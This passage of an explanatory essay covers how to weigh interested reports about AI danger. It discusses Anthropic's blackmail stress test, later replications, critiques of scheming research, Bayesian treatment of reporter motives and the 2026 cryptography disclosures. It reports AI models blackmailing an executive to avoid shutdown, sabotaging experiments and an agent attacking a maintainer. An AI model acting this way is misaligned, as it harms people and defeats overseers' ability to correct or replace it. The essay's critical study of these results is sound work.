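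Anthropic explained the main limits of the experiment. It had repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. The emails ruled out the alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and board were unreachable, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They also mentioned the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have nudged the models to use both. Anthropic knew of no similar case in real use and did not expect such scenarios to be common with the models of the time.

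Tuning the prompts on Claude probably made Anthropic's products look worse compared with its rivals', which is the opposite of what we would expect from a company protecting its commercial interests. But Anthropic also benefited from showing that other companies' models behaved the same way, after a month of bad publicity about its own. It concluded that the behaviour was a sign of "a more fundamental risk" rather than a quirk of any company's approach. The rates show that many companies' models would blackmail someone in this scenario, but not whether the cause is built into the technology or is a gap in training that several companies happened to share.

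Anthropic's claims about motive were also stronger than its evidence. It attributed the harmful actions to "deliberate strategic reasoning", based on the models' chain of thought, the text they write before they act. Elsewhere in the report, it warned that this text may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. Anthropic also wrote that it was unclear how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, how much from faulty reasoning and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

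In another 500 runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. In about 107 runs it wrote that the situation was real, and it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those. In 324 runs it wrote that it was in a test, and it blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. Anthropic suggested that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail. That is possible, but the researchers did not assign the two beliefs at random. Whatever led the model to treat the story as real in some runs could also have led it to play out the blackmail.

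### How headlines retold the tests

Several headlines reported the behaviour without the conditions that produced it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline without mentioning the scenario. Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* presented the test result as a forecast about anyone who tried to shut the model down. The system card did not estimate that risk, and Anthropic had to block every other option to get the result.

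Other journalists included the caveats. In May, Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived", and Quartz quoted Anthropic's view that there was no major new risk. A month later Fortune reported that Anthropic had limited the models' choices in order to force the behaviour.

Journalists also repeated Anthropic's own interpretation. In June, VentureBeat wrote that the systems "deliberately chose harmful actions", which is close to Anthropic's wording. Comparing a news story with the original report would expose a condition the journalist left out, but not an overstatement the journalist copied. To find that, the reader has to compare the report's conclusions with its data.

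### What later tests found

Outside researchers have confirmed the behaviour in models from 2025. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 replication with 22 models and 100 runs per condition, found blackmail in 91% of runs with GPT-4.1 (Anthropic had reported 80%) and 99% with Gemini 2.5 Flash (Anthropic had reported 96%). It also found rates of 0% or 1% for five newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but 95% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 99% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) rebuilt the blackmail scenario and found that the models refused, although some replies reached a length limit before the refusal was complete.

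The rates may be low partly because models recognise a famous test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its replies, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder and less public scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signals that it was in a test. Recognition seems to explain some of the improvement in that model, but 7% is still far below the rates of 2025.

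Anthropic has also revised its explanation of the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute it largely to a gap in safety training. Anthropic had trained the Claude 4 models to behave well mostly on ordinary chat conversations that did not involve using tools as an agent. The researchers argue that the model treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in fiction. In one experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

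Training on scenarios similar to the test was less reliable. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A company could therefore publish an accurate and reassuring blackmail rate for a model that remained unsafe in other ways.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether what the models wrote about survival caused the blackmail. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models made by companies other than Anthropic. At each sentence, they had the model rewrite everything from that point on 100 times, and compared the outcomes with and without the sentence's content. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more than sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations",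 which made almost no difference. Macar and colleagues concluded that the talk of survival was more like a justification after the fact than a cause.

Their result concerns the model's sentences about survival, and the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout. In Anthropic's tests, the threat of replacement was enough to make some models resort to blackmail, even without a conflict over goals. The threat can therefore influence a model's behaviour even if the model's sentences about survival do not.

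*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes more than its evidence supports. It argues that stopping the blackmail leaves "the same underlying motive", which will reappear in another form, and cites four other kinds of misbehaviour from later tests. One of the four is helping a user commit fraud. Lynch and colleagues, who ran those tests, mostly classify it as harmful compliance, meaning the model did what the user asked. A model that obeys a dishonest user is not defending an aim of its own, so a single motive does not explain all four.

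The forecast has some support from outside the laboratory. In June 2025 Anthropic warned that agents with more freedom might act against people in real use. Lynch and colleagues describe a later incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. They interpret this as an attempt to coerce the volunteer. The attack shows that an agent can harm someone who gets in its way, but a single incident can't show how often that happens.

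### *Lessons from a Chimp*

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised the wider research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies dangers from AI. They do not deny that AI could scheme or threaten humanity, and they say they want better evidence because the risk is serious.

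They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", which her trainers took as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded all of the sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed them statistically. He found that trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. Nim also seemed to produce signs almost at random until he got what he wanted, and his most famous "sentence" was 16 signs begging repeatedly for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published.

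Summerfield and colleagues make four complaints about research on scheming:

- It relies on anecdotes. In the story from OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the model deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit, but a researcher had suggested using the site and did the browsing.
- It often lacks proper controls. One study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacking, although the model may simply have played badly.
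- It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model with contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver between them, and nobody would be alarmed. They argue that some tests in which models resist being shut down, a subject Palisade Research has studied, may show no more than that.
- It describes models in terms of human intentions. They counted 137 uses of "pretending" and related words in one paper, and compare a model to an actor, whose villainous roles reveal little about the actor's own wishes.

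They also think that sincere worry about powerful AI may make safety researchers more likely to see rogue behaviour in ambiguous data. Many of the papers come from a small, close-knit group whose members expect AI to match or surpass humans soon. The ape researchers had similar reasons to see what they hoped for, including fame and affection for the animals. Washoe's trainers, for instance, had raised her like a child.

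Some of the critics' objections to the blackmail test are unfair. They write that Anthropic admitted in supplementary material that it had closed off other options, but the main report explains this at length. Anthropic also ran controls without a threat or a conflict over goals. The critics are right, though, that the test provides little evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

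A researcher who worked on several of the criticised papers, including the one on blackmail, welcomed the call for rigour but defended the purpose of stress tests. If a company says that its model always follows its rules, one clear failure refutes that claim, even in a contrived scenario. But controls are essential when a researcher claims that a failure is likely. This is a good defence of publishing the blackmail result, but not of Anthropic's broader conclusions about a fundamental risk.

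The same researcher defended the language of beliefs and desires, arguing that if a model plays roles, the role users normally meet can have goals, and its safety matters. This is reasonable for Claude's usual persona, but in the blackmail tests the model played an AI named Alex. In a different test, about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Results for Alex may therefore overstate how often the usual persona would misbehave.

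Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the objection that the stakes are high enough to justify accepting weaker evidence. They reply that judging evidence by the importance of its conclusion encourages the bias they describe. However, they concede that AI changes quickly and that waiting for every possible control can make a study useless by the time it appears.

### Counting the runs

"The model did X" means little unless the reporter also says how many times they tried. If a model does something in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 independent runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

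| Number of runs | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour at least once | Chance of seeing a 0.1% behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

A patient tester will almost certainly find a striking transcript and can publish it without writing anything false. Blackmail in 96 of 100 runs is too frequent to be explained by selecting a rare run, but Anthropic did select the scenario. If a team tries 30 scenarios and reports the one that produced the most blackmail, its figure is accurate for that scenario but is little evidence about the other 29. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for failures by adjusting scenarios against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found its weakness.

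Too few runs can also make a model look safer than it is. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 runs. In one scenario that Lynch and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other models never did so in 20 runs each. A model that sabotaged the experiment 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs, so those ten results do not show that the models are safe even in that scenario.

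A rare behaviour can matter a lot when many people use a system. If users run an agent 10 million times a day and it does something harmful once in 10,000 uses, it causes harm 1,000 times a day. A test with 200 runs would have about a 2% chance of catching that behaviour.

The rate from a stress test applies only when similar conditions arise, so it cannot be multiplied by the total number of uses to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a model handles 10 million tasks a day and blackmails someone 96% of the time under conditions like those in the blackmail test. There would be about one case a day if those conditions arose once in every 10 million tasks, and about 960 if they arose once in every 10,000. Estimating how often they arise requires usage records that outsiders mostly lack.

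## Calculating how far an interest should lower belief

To evaluate a single claim from an alarming report, a reader needs three numbers. The first is the prior, which is how probable the reader thought the claim was before the report appeared. The other two describe the reporter. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann use p for the chance that the reporter would make the report if the claim were true, and q for the chance that they would make it if the claim were false. A perfect truth-teller has a p of 1 and a q of 0. Someone who flips a coin to decide what to say has equal p and q, so their reports are worthless as evidence.

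When a report arrives, only the ratio p/q, the likelihood ratio, changes belief. (Bovens and Hartmann write it the other way up, as q/p, which makes no difference to the result.) The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × p/q

A belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 3 turns them into 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

Both dishonesty and honest mistakes contribute to q. A reporter who wants a frightening result may check it less carefully, which raises q. Fear of the consequences of speaking may also keep reporters quiet about real dangers, which lowers p.

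### Three reporters

Suppose a reader gives a claim about an AI model a 10% chance of being true. Among 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. A disinterested reporter with a p of 0.9 and a q of 0.05 would report 90 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones, so 67% of the 135 reports would be true. The table compares this reporter with one who is eager for alarm and one who is reluctant to raise it. All the values of p and q are invented.

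| Reporter | p | q | Ratio | True claims reported | False claims reported | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% | 1.2% |
| Eager | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 25% | 1.6% |
| Reluctant | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 30 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 62.5% | 7.4% |

The eager reporter catches as many real dangers as the disinterested one but raises six times as many false alarms. The eager reporter's interest therefore lowers the likelihood ratio by a factor of six, from 18 to 3. Even so, the report more than doubles the reader's belief. A reader who ignores it because of the reporter's motives is treating the ratio as 1 when it is 3.

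### What silence is worth

Silence also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − p)/(1 − q). For the eager reporter, this is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, which lowers a belief of 10% to about 1.6%. If an organisation publicises every danger it can find and has not mentioned this one, it has probably found nothing. The reluctant reporter's silence has a ratio of 0.7/0.98 and lowers the belief only to about 7%, because that reporter would probably have kept quiet anyway.

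How far a reporter's silence should lower belief depends on the values of p and q, not only on their ratio. A reporter with a p of 0.09 and a q of 0.03 has the same ratio as the eager reporter but speaks a tenth as often, so its silence lowers a 10% belief only to 9.4%. Silence is also weak evidence if the reporter had no way of knowing whether the claim was true. A campaigning group that has never had access to a model has a low p for many claims about it, even if it would like to make them.

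### Why a statement against interest carries weight

A statement against interest is a report that harms its maker if people believe it. In the table, the reluctant reporter misses 70% of the real dangers, yet their reports shift belief almost as much as the disinterested reporter's. The usual rival explanation for an alarming report, that the reporter gained by making it, is weak here.

Whether a statement against interest is better evidence than a disinterested one depends on which reports the reluctance holds back. If a company's lawyers block two thirds of all alarming reports, true and false alike, p and q fall in the same proportion and the ratio stays at 18. If the company instead checks damaging results especially carefully before publishing them, q falls by a larger proportion than p. A p of 0.3 and a q of 0.01, for example, give a ratio of 30 and a belief of 77%.

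An employee who gives up shares in order to speak, as Coxon did, is also probably sincere, because people are less likely to lie when they lose something by speaking. That loss doesn't make the employee less likely to be mistaken.

Readers often cannot tell whether a report serves or harms its maker's interests. For example, Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into other organisations' systems could have helped or hurt its share sale. Suppose a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be eager or reluctant to report. If a report warrants 25% belief from an eager company and 62.5% from a reluctant one, the reader's belief should be 29%, not the midpoint of about 44%. This is because the eager company reports about 360 times in 1,000 and the reluctant one 48 times, so a report is 88% likely to come from an eager company. A reader therefore needs some positive evidence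 that the reporter expected to lose by a report before treating it as a statement against interest.

### The ceiling on a report nobody can check

Some reporters would raise an alarm whatever they found, perhaps because a fundraising campaign or a share sale depends on one. If there is a 0.2 chance that a reporter is like this, then q, the probability of an alarm when the claim is false, is at least 0.2. Since p, the probability of an alarm when the claim is true, cannot be higher than 1, the likelihood ratio p/q cannot exceed 5. The report can therefore raise a belief from 10% to at most 36%.

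A more dramatic claim doesn't raise the ceiling, and it usually starts from a lower prior. If the reader gave the claim a 1% chance, the same reporter could not raise that above 5%. Stronger language doesn't raise the ceiling either, because a reporter who would make the claim even if it were false could also word it strongly.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, derive the same kind of limit for a game with two urns, one holding mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A player has to guess which urn is in use and hears about a chip from someone who reports its colour truthfully 80% of the time. If 80% of the chips in each urn are its main colour, a red chip that the player draws has a ratio of 4, while a report of a red chip has a ratio of only 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. Even if each urn held a single colour, so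 that seeing one chip would identify the urn, the report's ratio could not exceed 0.8/0.2, or 4.

A tester can get past the ceiling by providing something that other people can check. If the tester publishes a test's transcripts and code, and a critic runs the test and gets the same result, the reader no longer depends on the tester's word.

### Reporters who can withhold but not lie

Selective reporting is a more common worry than invention because it is harder to expose. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) analysed how a decision-maker should treat people who supply verifiable information for their own ends. They found that an audience may learn everything a single interested party knows if it knows what information could exist, knows what the reporter wants and draws the right conclusions from silence.

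In a hypothetical example, ten companies have each measured how often their model misbehaves, and the rates are 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Each company can publish its true rate or say nothing, and each wants to look safe.

1. Customers at first assume that a silent company has the average rate, 5.5%. The companies with rates of 1% to 5% gain by publishing, so they do.
2. Silence now means a rate between 6% and 10%, with an average of 8%. The companies at 6% and 7% publish.
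3. The average of those left is 9%, so the company at 8% publishes, and then the one at 9% does too.
4. Only the company at 10% is still silent, and everybody knows its rate.

Economists call this process unravelling. It should also apply to a reporter who wants to cause alarm. If a tester describes a shocking transcript without giving the number of runs, a sceptical reader assumes the number would have made the transcript less shocking.

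Unravelling stops if customers infer nothing from silence, if they don't know that the measurement is possible, or if some companies have nothing to publish. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) includes this last possibility in its model, where a reporter may have no information and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose ten more companies, with the same spread of rates, never ran the test. The companies at 7% to 10% can now hide among them. Customers who reason correctly will assume an average of about 6.4% for all fourteen silent companies, which is lower than the true rate of any of the four that are hiding their results. Customers could identify those four if they knew which companies had run the test.

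According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition does not generally protect a naive or badly informed audience from being misled, but it can if the competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then gains by revealing what the other hides. OpenAI and Anthropic have opposed interests over whose model is safer, so each has a reason to publicise the other's flaws. But they have much the same interest in persuading investors that AI is extraordinarily powerful, so neither gains much by correcting an exaggeration of its power. A critic of the whole industry is more likely to correct one.

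Adding more reporters can even make things worse. Kartik and colleagues show that the effect depends on whether reporters lose more by disclosing information or by concealing it. Each reporter expects the others' reports to move the audience towards his or her own private belief.

- Concealing may be the costlier choice, because of fines or whistleblowers. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company that stays silent in these conditions is usually hoping that the audience will think better of it than the facts deserve. Other reporters are likely to spoil that hope, so each extra reporter encourages the rest to disclose.
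- Disclosing may be the costlier choice, because it gives secrets to competitors or takes staff time. A company with mildly good news then stays silent although the audience thinks worse of it than it should. If others are likely to correct the audience for free, the company has less reason to pay for disclosure. Each extra reporter discourages the rest, and the audience can end up knowing less, even when the reporters want opposite things.

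This suggests that penalizing AI companies for hiding incidents would do more than adding competitors or firms that test models. But the theory covers only evidence that a reporter cannot fake, so it fits descriptions of a model's behaviour better than interpretations or forecasts.

### Two reporters with the same interest

If two eager reporters make the same claim and each has a ratio of 3, a reader may multiply the ratios only if the reports are independent. Bovens and Hartmann call reports independent if, given whether the claim is true, the chance that one source reports it does not depend on what the other source says. Two independent reports have a combined ratio of 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, or 50%. If the second reporter only repeats the first, the second report adds nothing and belief stays at 25%. If the second copies the first half of the time and judges independently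 the other half, the combined ratio is about 4.4 and belief reaches 33%.

Reporters can also be dependent without copying each other. Two companies that both want to impress investors will tend to exaggerate at the same time, when investors are paying attention. Their false alarms then coincide, so the second adds little evidence to the first. Corroboration has to come from a source that neither shares the interest nor relies on the same data.

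Independent reports also support each other less if they are not quite about the same thing. Bovens and Hartmann imagine two sources who are helping to find a body in Tokyo, on a map with 100 equally likely squares. One says that it is in squares 41 to 60, the other that it is in squares 51 to 70. There is a 10% chance beforehand that both are right, a 20% chance that exactly one is, and a 70% chance that neither is. If each source has a ratio of 3, the chance that both are right becomes

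0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20/3 + 0.70/9), or about 41%.

If the sources instead name squares 50 to 60 and 51 to 61, the overlap is the same size but the chance is 49%. That is close to the 50% for two reports of exactly the same claim. Two alarming reports that both mention "deception" may overlap no more than the first pair.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In the same text, which each company posted on its website (Anthropic, 2026), they said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.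 The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government had said which algorithms were affected, or whether the flaws weakened them or broke them completely.

The companies had reasons both to impress and to reassure. A model that finds flaws in the internet's cryptography impresses investors. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of rumours in which Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, and the companies used the statement to argue against slowing legitimate research. They had grounds to worry about a slowdown. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign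 codes and protects US government ones, had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research.

A joint statement with two signatures counts as one report. If two teams found the same flaw without contact, their work would provide two independent checks on the mathematics, but the only public evidence that these teams worked separately is the statement they wrote together. They also did not say that they had found the same flaw. If each found a weakness in a different algorithm, each finding has only one team behind it.

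Governments provided better support. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, as Soghoian notes, so it could check the work. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. British experts may well have checked the mathematics, but they did not discover the flaw themselves.

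The NSA had an interest in announcing a new flaw, because it was already urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. But it also had an interest in staying quiet, because its codebreaking gets harder when the rest of the world abandons weak codes. Together with the British confirmation, its announcement is good evidence that the weaknesses are real.

The assurance that there was no immediate threat has weaker support. The US agencies reached that view "in consultation with these technology companies", and Caputo and colleagues describe the 5 December statements from the companies and the administration as coordinated. All of them wanted to prevent a panic, and might have said the same about a more serious flaw. Suppose a reader thought it 90% likely that there was no immediate threat, and that the companies would give the assurance with probability 0.95 if it was true and 0.6 if it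 was false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, so the assurance raises the reader's belief only to 93%. Hearing it again from an agency that formed its view with the companies would add very little.

Many other people commented, but their comments were often based on the same document. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded from the NSA's technical guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of algorithms, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The guidance told operators to find and replace those curves but still allowed some alternatives. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the list of alternatives. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified them, so he would have expected to see them with or without a new attack. On his reading, p and q are nearly equal, so the list is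 weak evidence. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the guidance does not describe any of the algorithms as broken.

According to Soghoian, the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one of the curves, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare sells internet security, said the company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that elliptic curves and RSA, another common system, were affected. Both accounts could go back to the same few briefings, so a reader should not count them as independent evidence.

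Withholding the methods keeps the public below the ceiling, because readers outside the government can only rely on what others tell them. Anthropic's earlier cryptography research was easier to judge. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on two systems that Anthropic published in July. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, checking a complete attack of that kind is extremely easy, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The other was a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. Checking a speed-up can require experts, even with a formal proof.

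On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, after sharing it with outside cryptographers, who judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Publication made that research less alarming within days. Nobody outside the briefings can show whether the withheld findings are also less alarming than they seem, or worse than the companies admit.

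The companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since publishing an attack could help criminals. But that reason also prevents unravelling. A sceptical reader normally assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the reporter's case, but a company would withhold these methods whether the flaw was minor or devastating. If the attack can actually run, outsiders could generate new secret keys and ask the companies to recover them, which would prove the attack without revealing how it works. If the weakness is purely theoretical, independent cryptographers would have to see the mathematics and be free to say what they thought of it, as Soghoian recommends.

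### How far the answer depends on the guesses

Nobody knows p and q for a real AI company, and readers start from different priors. The table shows how much both matter.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 14% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 36% | 83% |
| 18 | 15% | 67% | 95% |

Two people who agree completely about a reporter's motives can therefore still disagree about the claim. Belief is most sensitive to q when q is small. If the reluctant reporter's q is 0.05 instead of 0.02, belief after its report falls from 62.5% to 40%, and few readers could tell a 2% chance of a false report from a 5% one. For the eager reporter, moving q from 0.3 to 0.35 lowers belief only from 25% to about 22%. A sensible reader tries several values of q and trusts only a conclusion that holds for all the plausible ones.

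Each claim also needs its own values. Anthropic's blackmail rates should get a high ratio because other researchers have repeated the test. Its conclusion about a fundamental risk should get a much lower ratio, because a company convinced of the danger might have written the same thing about many different results. A reader who has already lowered the prior because "AI companies always exaggerate" should not lower the ratio for the same reason, since that would count the interest twice.

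A reporter's record is the best guide to p and q, if the reader knows how earlier reports turned out. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) contrasts this with judging a source by whether it agrees with what one already believes. In its simulations of 50 people exchanging information, those who based their trust on agreement sometimes split into camps with firmly opposed beliefs. Each camp came to distrust the other so much that it took contrary reports as evidence for its own view. People who are already sure that AI danger is hype, or that AI will cause a catastrophe, can treat every contrary report the same way.

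Known outcomes can correct such errors. Arnold and colleagues had AI models judge how much to trust reporters in the urn game, and the models often refused to use a report when the description mentioned the reporter's race. When the researchers ran the game for twelve rounds and revealed the truth after each, the difference in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records nearly vanished in four of the five set-ups. People who read alarming reports about AI seldom get such repeated feedback on whether the reports were true, and people who read forecasts of catastrophe never do.

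### Belief and precaution

A reader can think a claim is probably false and still act on it. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss, it is worth taking when the probability of the danger multiplied by the loss is greater than the precaution's cost. Suppose a bank can replace a vulnerable system for $1 million and would lose $50 million if someone broke it. Replacement is worthwhile if the probability is above 2%. The eager reporter's 25% and the disinterested reporter's 67% are both above that, so the bank can decide to replace the system without first arguing about motives.

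A reporter's motives can change the decision when precautions are expensive. If rushing to replace the system raises the bank's cost to $20 million, the probability must exceed 40% to justify replacing it. The probability is high enough with the reluctant reporter (62.5%) but not with the eager one (25%). Rushing can raise the cost because, as Soghoian warns, a hasty change of cryptography can take important systems out of service.

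Several experts on the cryptography findings treated the two questions separately. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said that Anthropic's published research had not reduced its confidence in the post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Hurst thought that he and Valsorda could know what to do without settling their disagreement.

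Waiting is risky here even if no attack works yet. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. A hospital whose records must stay private for decades therefore has more reason to hurry than a shop whose messages no longer matter after a week, even if both find the companies' claim equally believable.

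## What scientific journals have learned about declaring interests

Readers can allow for a reporter's interests only if they know about them. Medical journals require authors to declare their interests. Researchers have measured how sponsorship relates to results, how readers respond to declarations, and how often authors fail to declare an interest.

### What the common form asks for

Thousands of medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets standards for medical publishing. The current form has 13 items. The first covers all support for the work itself, including money, materials and help with writing, with no time limit. The other 12 cover the past 36 months.

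Authors have to declare ties to any organisation, commercial or not, whose interests the article might affect, even if the article never mentions that organisation. Someone who writes about how common high blood pressure is, for example, should list every tie to a maker of blood-pressure drugs. Readers of an alarming report about AI can check whether the person who wrote it has the same kinds of ties.

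| The form asks about | Possible equivalent for a report about AI |
|---|---|
| Support for the work | Who paid for the test, and who supplied the model or computing time |
| Grants and contracts | A testing firm's contracts with the AI company it tests, or with a rival |
| Fees for consulting, lectures and expert testimony | Payment for advising an AI company, or for testifying against one in court |
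| Patents, royalties and licences | A patent on a safeguard against the danger, or royalties from a book about it |
| Shares and share options | An employee's stake in the AI company |
| Leadership roles, paid or unpaid | A seat on the board of a group that campaigns for or against regulation |

The form has no column for amounts, so a researcher with $500 of shares and one with $50 million could give identical answers, though by Thompson's measures their conflicts differ greatly in severity. It also covers only the past three years, so it would record an employee's shares but not the company's plan to go public next month.

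According to *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*, the original 2009 form also covered the finances of authors' spouses and young children. The current form doesn't list them. Rivalries and strongly held beliefs, which ICMJE accepts can be conflicts, fit only under the last item, "other financial or non-financial interests", and no item covers what the author stands to lose.

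The rules that go with the form cover more useful information. Under ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), an article should explain the sponsor's role in designing the study, analysing the data and writing the text, whether the sponsor could restrict publication, and what access the authors had to the data. ICMJE (2026) added that when academics work with people outside academia, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data. If an AI company pays an outside tester, readers learn less from knowing about the payment than from knowing whether the company chose the tests or could block the results.

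### Whether sponsorship goes with results

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 in 100 of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51).

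Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

The gap between results and conclusions was much wider in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which examined 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Of the 22 reviews whose authors had ties to the food industry, 4 had results that favoured the drinks and 18 had favourable conclusions, so at least 14 reached a favourable conclusion without a favourable result. Of the other 9, none had favourable results and 1 had a favourable conclusion. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in Anthropic's blackmail report, where the conclusions went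 further than the data.

Lundh and colleagues attribute the overall difference to an industry bias. But readers cannot tell from their ratio of 1.27 how much to discount a sponsored study, because companies may also pick more promising products to test. Suppose half of all products work, and independent studies are favourable for 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. Half of independent studies would then be favourable, and a favourable result would have a likelihood ratio of 9. At a ratio of 1.27, sponsored studies would be favourable 63.5% of the time.

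If the increase comes entirely from favourable results for products that don't work, sponsored studies favour 37% of those products and the ratio drops to 2.4. If it arises only because sponsors test better products, 67% of which work, the ratio stays at 9 and their results deserve as much weight as those of other studies. The true ratio may be anywhere between 2.4 and 9.

A drug company nearly always wants its product to look good, while an AI company may gain or lose from a report that its model is dangerous. The medical evidence therefore applies most directly to an AI company's reassuring results about its own models. It is also a reason to check a testing firm's alarming results when the firm sells the remedy.

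### How bias arises without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a company can distort the evidence about its products without inventing data. The simplest is to keep unwelcome research private. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

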